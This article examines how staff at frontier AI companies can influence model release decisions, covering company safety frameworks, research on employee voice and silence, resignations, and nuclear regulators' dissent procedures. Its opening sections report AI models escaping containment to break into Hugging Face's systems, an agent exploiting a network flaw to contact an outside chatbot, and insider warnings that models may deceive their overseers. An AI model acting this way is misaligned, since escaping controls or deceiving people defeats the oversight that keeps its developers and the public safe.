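# Employee voice in AI companies' safety decisions, and outside recourse when concerns are rebuffed

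## Who decides on a release and what staff know

Employee voice in AI safety is the influence that employees of AI companies have, or try to have, over what their employers do with dangerous models. It is mainly an issue at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Engineers and researchers there build a model, test it and use it in their own work before the public can, but executives decide whether to release it.

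That last step, making a model available outside the company, is the *release decision*. *Internal deployment*, which means letting staff use the model, is a separate decision that often comes earlier. Each of the three companies has published a *safety framework*, a set of rules on which dangers it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a set level of danger. *Voice* means telling people who can change a decision that they should change it. An *internal channel* is any route inside the company for raising a concern, from a talk with a manager to an anonymous line to the board. *External recourse* means taking the concern to someone outside the company, such as a regulator, legislator, court or journalist.

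### One model's route through OpenAI

OpenAI has described its process publicly, partly because of a failure. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then tightened its requirements and published them on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese account of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

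OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how the first stage works. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's safety framework. Also concerned about the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding after further tests. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

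The August post uses "we" throughout and does not name the person or body that ordered the pause. OpenAI was more specific about alarms. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Some staff can therefore stop work during training, though only one piece of work at a time.

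A company can be slow to use this power. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the halt, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working towards full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

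The rules on who weighs the test results come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which still refers readers to the first for the details of deployment decisions. The evidence comes in two reports. A Capabilities Report gathers the results of automated tests of what the model can do. A Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains.

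Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The group can decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper research first. It also reviews the safeguards and can recommend deployment, request more testing, or propose other safeguards if it finds the current ones too weak.

The group can only recommend, though. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI calls this decision-maker "OpenAI Leadership". Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

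The framework does not assign either report to a named team, and in the summer of 2026 it became harder to tell who produced the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report, and Constantin's outlet admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Both sides accept that different senior people are now responsible for each area of risk, but they disagree about whether a single team still brings the work together. This matters for staff because someone who tests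 for biological risk may see little of the cybersecurity results.

In the next stage, employees use the model for real work, for instance through a staff version of ChatGPT. This gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, so the model must first pass tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and of how easily people can monitor it. According to 日本時事新聞, some of the testing involves replaying recorded coding sessions to see how the new model would act.

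Such tests miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of staff access to a model built for very long tasks. Their use of it exposed new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI cut off access and built new tests from what it had learned. This is probably the clearest published example of why staff knowledge matters, because the evidence came from people working with the model and nobody outside could have supplied it.

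The review rules are also looser for internal use than for release. The Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. Among agents that only staff will use, OpenAI lists those that substantially increase capability, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Under the November rules, the group *may* check decisions at any of the three stages.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it further and reviews again any alarms it set off during staff use. If the model is among the most capable, outside organisations do some of the testing. OpenAI publishes the results in a "system card", and leadership then decides whether to release the model.

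OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above the company's leadership in release decisions. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before a final review. His testimony is decent evidence of a working check at the top, but it doesn't show that a worried engineer can trigger that check.

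That engineer, like any OpenAI employee, may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though OpenAI withholds some highly sensitive information. Employees may also report a suspected breach of the framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. Under the November rules, they may propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. None of these rights gives employees a vote on the release or a veto over it.

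### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's current framework is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. Its main instrument is the Risk Report, which the commentator thezvi describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as an overall account of the company's risks, due every three to six months, with threat models, evidence, protections and a review of past decisions. The report must also give Anthropic's reasons for going ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that a report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when the company's case rests partly on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The Trust is a group of trustees whose job is to hold Anthropic to its public mission. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the Trust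 can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. On paper this is a stronger outside check than a purely advisory panel, but the approval rule applies only to marginal-risk arguments, and the Trust exercises its power through reports that Anthropic itself writes.

Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) identifies the Launch Review forum as the committee that approves releases at Google DeepMind. A third-party summary of the company's safety framework, ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, describes a rule that an internal governance body, possibly the same forum, must approve a written safety case before broad deployment. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that DeepMind had begun to require safety case reviews for large internal rollouts once a model reached certain capability levels. This is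 a firmer commitment on internal deployment than OpenAI's, which uses the word "may". The current version of the framework, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), was published on 17 April and added a section on governance. frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the section thin and said the framework still relies on internal judgement.

This vagueness is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. The researchers often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on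 internal audit. All three companies discussed here have since issued new documents, so the individual scores are out of date. The scores also measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Still, an employee who wants to object needs to know whom to persuade, and most of these companies' published rules gave little help with that.

### What staff can see and outsiders cannot

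Outsiders learn about a model mostly when it comes out. OpenAI promises to publish its test results for major deployments but reserves the right to redact them. Outside evaluators see more, but not as much as staff do. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a pilot programme for them appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

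California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found a model's safeguards too weak, the chief executive could still judge the remaining risk acceptable and release the model, because the company's framework on its face leaves that judgement to the chief executive. An engineer who thought the decision reckless might have good reasons but no rule violation to report.

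Staff knowledge is also incomplete. An employee who has seen a model cheat on a test may not know about the safeguards another team has built against such cheating. An employee's concern is therefore good evidence of what that person saw but weaker evidence of the model's overall risk.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. They said the models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders thought the problem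 could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and mentioned that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reported, neither spokesperson disputed that the debates took place.

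The article cannot show how common these doubts are among employees. Its "more than two dozen sources" include people outside the companies, and Mills does not break them down by employer or job. The phrase "many employees" does not come from a survey, and alarmed people are presumably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

Public statements support the technical side of the story. OpenAI has written about the break-in at Hugging Face and about failures that its tests missed, and in September Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". But only the unnamed sources support the charge against executives, and they are expressing a fear about future choices more than reporting past ones.

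According to Mills, both companies are debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models and keep them for internal use. A model that is never released never goes through a release review and may never get a system card, but it can still work inside the company with access to code and infrastructure. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If the companies do stop releasing these models, staff will be almost the only people able to notice that something is wrong.

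## Speaking up, leaving and staying silent

An employee who thinks a release decision is wrong can try to change it, leave the company or say nothing. Most writing on this choice starts from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) by the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked what customers, citizens and members of organisations do when something they depend on gets worse.

### Hirschman's scheme

In Hirschman's terms, *exit* means leaving, as when a customer buys another brand or an employee resigns. Managers notice the loss but learn little about its cause. *Voice* is any attempt to change a bad situation instead of escaping it. It takes more effort than leaving and works only if somebody listens, but managers can learn from it exactly what is wrong. *Loyalty* is an attachment to the organisation that makes people slower to leave. Hirschman thought it useful because people who expect to stay have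 a reason to push for improvement.

Threatening to leave can give employees' objections more weight, if managers believe the threat and would be hurt by the departures. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned. By 22 November the company had agreed to bring Altman back. The episode shows how much leverage the staff had. Because they wanted their chief executive back and were not objecting to a dangerous model, it doesn't show whether they would use that leverage for safety.

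Easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman got this idea from the Nigerian state railway, which ran badly for years despite competition from trucks. The shippers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railway lost the customers who would have complained loudest. Public money covered its losses, so its managers hardly felt the departures. An AI company could be in a similar position if the researchers most worried about safety leave first and plenty of other people want their jobs.

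Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left the company around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to go and pursue one's own. OpenAI lost several senior people who cared about safety, and its later critics could leave more easily because they had Anthropic to go to.

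Voice also differs from complaint, dissent and whistleblowing. Suppose an engineer thinks her company tested a model for biological risk too briefly. If she grumbles that the testing took up three of her weekends, she is making a complaint, which some time off might settle. If she tells a colleague that the release is a mistake, she is dissenting, but not to anyone who could postpone it. If she asks the head of safety to hold the model back and repeat the tests, she is using voice.

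Whistleblowing also involves an accusation of wrongdoing. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, whose definition many researchers use, describe it as disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. The engineer would be blowing the whistle if she reported, inside or outside the company, that it had skipped tests it had promised to run. If the company ran every promised test but she thinks the tests were too weak, she disagrees with its judgement, and "voice" is the better word for raising that concern.

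### What employees keep to themselves

Hirschman wrote less about people who stay and keep quiet. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees, who were also part-time MBA students at a large urban university, about times when they had felt unable to raise something with a superior. They worked in fields such as finance, consulting, advertising and pharmaceuticals, and had been in their current jobs for an average of four years.

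Of the 40 employees, 34 had at least once kept an important issue from their bosses, and about half said they were generally comfortable raising problems. The subject they most often kept quiet about was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, mentioned by 37.5%, while 35% had held back problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it. Fewer had kept quiet about the subjects closest to a dispute over a model release, with 22.5% mentioning disagreement with company policies or decisions and 20% mentioning ethics or fairness.

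The interviewees feared for their reputations slightly more than for their jobs. Twelve worried about getting a label such as "troublemaker", eleven worried about damaging a relationship, ten thought speaking up would change nothing, and nine feared punishment such as dismissal or a lost promotion. One woman at a consulting firm said she wondered whether she would "become an outcast in the family". With so few people, the order of these reasons means little. If three more people had feared punishment, it would have been as common as the fear of being labelled.

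Milliken and her co-authors also suggested why employees are so afraid of being labeled a "troublemaker." In their account, colleagues trust the person less and stop sharing information. The person then finds it harder to get cooperation, does worse work and loses more standing. The researchers call this explanation speculative, and they based it on what employees expected to happen, not on observations of people who spoke up.

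Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uneasy about raising it. A manager who hears from nobody could therefore have a problem that the whole team knows about.

Milliken and colleagues note that their sample was small, young and fairly inexperienced, and that people may misremember old decisions. They also asked about silence but not about how often the same people had spoken up. The 34 out of 40 therefore includes anyone who had stayed silent even once, and we can't use it to work out how often employees with a concern keep it to themselves.

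In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) report four studies of beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large corporation, then surveyed people elsewhere to see whether they held the same beliefs. In the last two studies, they built questionnaires for five of the beliefs and found that the answers helped explain silence even after accounting for other known factors.

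Accounts differ on the number of interviews. Edmondson's own article in HR Magazine, *The importance of psychological safety*, refers to more than 230 employees of a multinational high-tech company, while the website Business Psychology gives 190. The two figures may describe different parts of the project.

*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a summary on the blog From the pages, lists the five beliefs. People assume that their boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally. They think they need solid data or a ready solution before they speak up. They believe they should not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in front of others, and they expect speaking up to harm their careers.

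The belief about solid data could be a particular problem at AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Nobody can prove an estimate like that, and an engineer who waits for solid evidence of the danger may not get it until an accident happens.

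These habits seem to come from more than fear of a particular boss. Edmondson reports that staff held back even suggestions for improving a work process, which one would expect a manager to welcome. Business Psychology traces the beliefs to a lifetime of dealing with parents, teachers and coaches. If that is right, a company cannot expect a new reporting line alone to undo them, however well it protects the people who use it.

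Managers still affect whether employees speak up. NYU Stern, New York University's business school, describes three later studies: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. People who felt they had little power were more likely to stay silent, but this tendency was much weaker when they saw their supervisor as open to input. The experiment helps because surveys alone don't establish whether feeling powerless causes silence or is only correlated with it.

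Most of this research relies on self-reports. People who think of themselves as cautious may describe both their beliefs and their behaviour that way, so a questionnaire can make the two look more closely linked than they are. Neither interviews nor questionnaires can establish whether a fear was justified, or whether the boss would have acted differently after hearing the concern.

### Equity, a small job market and the mission

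Staff at AI companies have financial reasons to stay silent about safety concerns. Much of their pay is equity in the company, which they typically earn over several years. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff work "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. Equity also gives employees a financial interest in the releases they might want to delay.

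Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, a policy that The Information says it has since removed. The rule made it more expensive to leave and then speak out. But an early employee who has sold enough shares never to need another salary can resign or object at little risk, while a recent hire has yet to earn most of that money.

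The job market can also strengthen or weaken an employee's position. Rivals compete for well-known researchers, who can leave easily and can therefore threaten to. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so people who want to keep doing that work must choose among a few employers with similar practices. Someone labeled a "troublemaker" at one company could carry that reputation to another, although the evidence for this in AI is limited.

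*Taking Voice Seriously*, a political science article that looks back at Hirschman's book after fifty years, helps explain this mixture. It argues that leaders should respond to discontent when members can leave easily, and also when members cannot leave and so organise and explain what has gone wrong. Leaders are less likely to respond, it argues, when leaving is possible but difficult. The article is about public goods, not employers, but many AI staff are probably in this middle position. Those who can leave most easily are often the senior people whose objections would have counted most.

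Belief in the mission works like Hirschman's loyalty. Someone who joined a company to make AI safe has a strong reason to stay and argue. But the same person may think the company is more careful than its rivals and that public criticism would only help those rivals. In that case loyalty discourages both exit and voice, which Hirschman's more hopeful account of loyalty doesn't fully cover.

### What insiders have told AIWI

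The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, supports AI company insiders who have concerns. In summer 2025 it launched a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and described interviews with current and former staff. Many of those interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using an official channel would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

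That last answer is close to what Milliken's interviewees said about labels and relationships. It matters because a company can truthfully say it has never fired anyone for raising a concern and still have staff who keep quiet. However, AIWI did not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them, and it was campaigning at the time. Its relations with AI companies also vary. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

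AIWI's 2026 staff survey should give a broader picture. AIWI designed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover which concerns employees know of, what stops them from speaking up, which channels they use and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI says it will publish a report but will not rank the companies.

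Until that report appears, the survey's design gives some idea of how far to trust its results. All questions are optional, including the name of the employer, which protects people but makes it hard to know who has answered. AIWI therefore asks about details that only insiders should know and checks for contradictory answers. It promises to collect no metadata, yet it also says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch impostors, and this inconsistency might deter a nervous employee from taking part. Volunteers will also differ from the people who ignored the invitation, so the survey could be more reliable on which barriers exist than on how common they are.

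### Resignation as protest

A researcher who leaves an AI company still has to live with whatever it releases, whereas a customer who gives up on a brand of car can stop caring about its quality. Hirschman observed that exit is never complete when an organisation's work affects everyone, and that the person who leaves may have good reason to keep fighting from outside. Resignation can be a form of voice, but only if the person explains it. Someone who leaves "to spend time with family" gives managers little information and the public none.

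Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI is the best-known example. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned within hours. On 17 May, Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

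On this account, Leike tried voice first, left when it failed, and then used his departure to reach the public. OpenAI's leaders did not concede his main charge, but Altman agreed with him that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then defended the company's record in a joint statement, saying it had helped lay the foundations for deploying advanced systems safely.

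The results were mixed. The research lost its two most senior advocates, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and spread its work across other groups. On 28 May the board created the Safety and Security Committee, whose chair later testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. The timing suggests that the resignations may have prompted the board to create the committee, but OpenAI was also starting to train its next major model, which gave the board a separate reason to act.

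Other departures that year partly fit Hirschman's picture of a company losing its critics, but not all of them were protests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work after Leike left, then joined him at Anthropic in August. Schulman said that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October, saying he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish.

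Exit can also encourage the people who stay to speak up. In a 1993 essay on East Germany, Hirschman revised his earlier view that leaving mostly weakens protest. The mass escape through Hungary in 1989 had helped bring those who remained onto the streets. A public resignation from an AI company could have a similar effect by showing colleagues that others share their doubts. In September 2026 Fortune reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already signed a joint protest letter in July, so the resignation cannot have prompted it, though the same alarm may have led to both.

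### Keeping quiet to keep influence

Many people who could resign decide they will do more good inside. Hirschman, writing during the Vietnam War, wondered why so few American officials who opposed it had resigned in public protest. He noticed that their reasoning trapped them, because the worse the policy became, the more necessary their moderating influence seemed.

Hirschman also described what happened to the doubters who stayed, drawing on James Thomson, who had worked in the White House. Colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters. The dissenters could feel that they had done their duty, and everyone else could predict what they would say and discount it.

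A researcher who wants to avoid a bad label might say nothing about small matters and save their credibility for an important decision. This is a reasonable plan if Milliken and colleagues are right about how such a label spreads. An AI company makes many decisions about training, staff use and release, and the people in charge will probably stop listening to someone who fights every one. Resigning has a drawback too, because less worried people would take over the work if the most worried researchers all left.

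A researcher who stays silent now in order to speak up at an important decision may never feel that the decision has arrived. Each release is only a little riskier than the last, another is always coming, and colleagues with the same doubts may take the silence for agreement. Other people cannot tell strategic silence from ordinary silence, and the researcher may not be able to either. The researcher could reduce this risk by writing down in advance which test results or broken promises would be bad enough to speak up about, and sharing the list with a trusted colleague.

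Some insiders stay at their companies and report concerns anonymously. AIWI has collected 22 whistleblower cases from AI and tech companies, 16 of them anonymous. The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026 and involve Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting, often through journalists, is now far outpacing public disclosure. Its collection can include only cases that became public, so it misses concerns that managers resolved privately.

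An anonymous source gets the warning out while keeping their job, equity and access to internal information. But the source cannot openly defend the warning in internal meetings, and readers cannot judge how much the source knew. Executives can dismiss the story as the work of a few malcontents, and colleagues who agree with it don't know whom to talk to.

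## Advice, consent and veto

The effect of an employee's open objection to a release depends on what the procedure then requires of the decision-maker. *Advice* is the weakest form of employee voice, because the decision-maker must hear the employee's view but may go ahead anyway. *Consent* means the decision cannot take effect until a named person signs. *Veto* means someone can stop the decision, and the people who want it cannot restart it on their own authority.

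A consent requirement and a veto can both block a release, but they differ when nobody acts. If the evaluation lead is on holiday, a release that needs her signature has to wait, while one she can only veto goes ahead. Consent therefore suits checks that a company wants every time, and a veto suits rare emergencies.

A mechanism's name often doesn't show whether it provides advice, consent or a veto. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, staff can file a "non-concurrence" against a draft document. A manager can sign the document anyway, so a non-concurrence is advice, even though its name suggests withheld consent. A required "sign-off" is also only advice if the chief executive can find somebody else to sign.

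It is useful to ask who can overrule an objection, whether that person must give written reasons, and who sees them. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) compared the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures with those of four other organisations. At the US Food and Drug Administration's drug evaluation centre, a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. The recommendation is still only advice, but ignoring it takes some effort. The centre also improved its staff survey results by making differing opinions much more visible. A manager can get away with a weak explanation if only the objector reads it, but this is harder if a board reads it too.

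By this standard, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives advice, because the company's leadership can decide without it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a form of consent over some Risk Reports, but trustees hold that power, not employees. At many companies, it is hard to tell whether the power is advice, consent or veto. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they scored used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development.

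### Four ways to give staff a say

The mildest mechanism is to attach written dissent to the memo that asks executives to approve a release. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar with its own documents. Staff send a draft to everyone who has to review it, and each reviewer signs a block on the document. *Fission Stories #194*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that monitors nuclear safety, describes an inspection report that ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed this way. If one of them had still disagreed after discussion, that person would have been listed on the block as not concurring and would have filled in a form, and the agency would have had to reply in writing.

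But the reply can come too late. Harrison notes that the NRC's rules allowed a manager to sign a contested document before the agency had finished evaluating the objection, if there was a "compelling reason". Harrison recommended that managers first coordinate with the head of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the procedure. An AI company that copied the rule would need to define "compelling reason", or managers would probably count an announced launch date as one.

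Written dissent that doesn't change a decision can still help outsiders ask better questions about it later. In a letter of 18 September 2026, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators asked the NRC for the non-concurrences its staff had filed, as part of an inquiry into a sweeping revision of the agency's rules. The prospect of outsiders using such records may make a company's lawyers reluctant to let staff put objections in writing.

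Required sign-off goes further, because the release memo is incomplete until the team that tested the model signs it. This only works if the company decides in advance who signs and what the signature certifies. An evaluator can reasonably certify that the team ran the planned tests and that the memo reports the results correctly. Certifying that the model is safe is much harder, and it would shift blame for a bad release onto someone who didn't make the decision. The company also has to decide what happens after a refusal, because the evaluator has no power of consent if their manager can sign instead.

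Stop-work authority lets staff halt an activity first and argue about it afterwards. In construction and the oil industry, it usually means any worker may stop a task that looks dangerous until someone has dealt with the hazard. OpenAI has a narrower version, which requires staff to pause a training run or test if they cannot clear an alarm within 30 minutes. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the alarm may come up to 30 minutes after the monitoring tools detect a problem, so a run could continue for an hour before anyone has to stop it.

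Under OpenAI's rule, uncertainty is enough to stop a run, whereas an employee who objects to a release normally has to show that it is dangerous. This is a veto over a single run, although its strength depends on who can restart the run and on what grounds. It doesn't cover a release, where the model may be behaving normally and the dispute is about what other people could do with it.

The fourth mechanism is an appeal to people who neither manage the objector nor report to the executive who made the decision, such as a committee of independent board members. This is still an internal channel, even if every committee member works elsewhere. Its grade depends equally on the committee's powers and on whether the release waits for the committee's answer. A committee that has the power to reverse a release but meets a month afterward can only advise on the next one.

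### The Differing Professional Opinion programme

The NRC has run one of the most thoroughly documented systems for staff dissent. A Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) is a formal challenge to a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. Employees can object to a draft through non-concurrence and, if that fails, file a DPO once the agency has issued the document. The current rules come from a directive the NRC (2023) approved in July 2023.

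The agency normally expects employees to discuss the disagreement with their managers before filing a DPO. They then fill in a form that describes the agency's position, their own view, its importance for safety, what might happen if the agency rejects it, and some alternatives. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, and may suggest members for the panel that will review it. An employee who doesn't want to be identified can ask a willing manager to file the DPO instead. The programme doesn't accept fully anonymous submissions, though the agency may refer them to other offices.

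A programme manager screens the form and may arrange a meeting between the employee and the decision-maker to seek a quick settlement. If they don't settle, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from the employee's list if there is one. The chair must be a senior official and can't be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position.

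The panel first writes a summary of the issues and asks the employee to agree to it, so that the review addresses the right question. It then examines records, interviews people and can consult experts from outside the agency on very specialised questions. It isn't supposed to consider the employee's qualifications or motives. The conclusions and recommendations in its report do not bind the decision-maker.

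That decision-maker is normally the head of the office or region that issued the disputed document, or a deputy. This is probably the programme's weakest point, because even after an independent review, the part of the agency that the employee says is wrong makes the final decision. The decision-maker must explain the decision in writing, and the employee must carry out any resulting work, even if they still disagree.

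An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff official. If the office concerned reports directly to the commissioners who lead the agency, the commissioners hear the appeal instead. Contractors can file a DPO but cannot appeal. The official who hears the appeal need not appoint a new panel, so the review is more senior but not necessarily more independent.

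The directive sets these targets for a first decision:

| Step | Target in business days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick settlement | 10 |
| Forming the panel | 10 |
| Panel review and report | 75 |
| Written decision | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

An appeal has its own target of 77 business days. If the employee takes the full 15 days to file one, the whole process can take 227 business days, or about ten months, without missing a target. Managers can act sooner on a DPO that seems to involve an immediate danger to the public or a decision pending before the commissioners, but the directive leaves this to their judgement.

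#### How many cases, and what happened to them

Staff rarely use the programme. The NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004. It had decided 24 of them, and an employee had withdrawn one. The agency makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year, but Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, estimated from public case numbers that staff still filed fewer than a dozen DPOs a year. The NRC's count doesn't show how many of the 24 decisions favoured the employee.

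Individual cases at least show that panels don't automatically side with management. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes two panels, with no members in common, that each sided with the employee. In one case, at the Columbia nuclear plant, the employee argued that the NRC had improperly dismissed safety concerns. In the other, the employee argued that the agency had been too harsh, because five violations it recorded at the Cooper plant in Nebraska in 2017 did not break any rule. Neither panel could impose its view, so their findings were not final.

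In a third case, in 2017, staff filed a DPO after the NRC had already approved requests from the owner of the Palo Verde nuclear plant. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, the panel reported on 5 June, the responsible director decided 23 days later, on 28 June, and the agency published the file on 21 July.

#### What reviewers criticised

Harrison's review collected more than 400 concerns about DPOs and non-concurrences from surveys, interviews and written comments. People who had filed objections mainly doubted that the procedures were effective, while the managers who decided the cases mainly complained about the time and effort. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not confirm or refute the other concerns, including those about independence and objectivity.

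Managers and staff interviewed for the review largely agreed that the NRC would keep both programmes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to be heard and answered. That purpose is rather discouraging for an employee who believes a reactor is unsafe, but being heard and answered is all that a right to advise guarantees.

The 2023 directive adopted several of Harrison's proposals. It introduced the quick-settlement stage, allowed deputies to decide cases and permitted panels of fewer than three people. It also created a pool of experts, the "Tiger Team", who can advise on how to handle a case. Most of these changes save time. The expert pool might also improve the quality of reviews, but the panel's report is still not binding.

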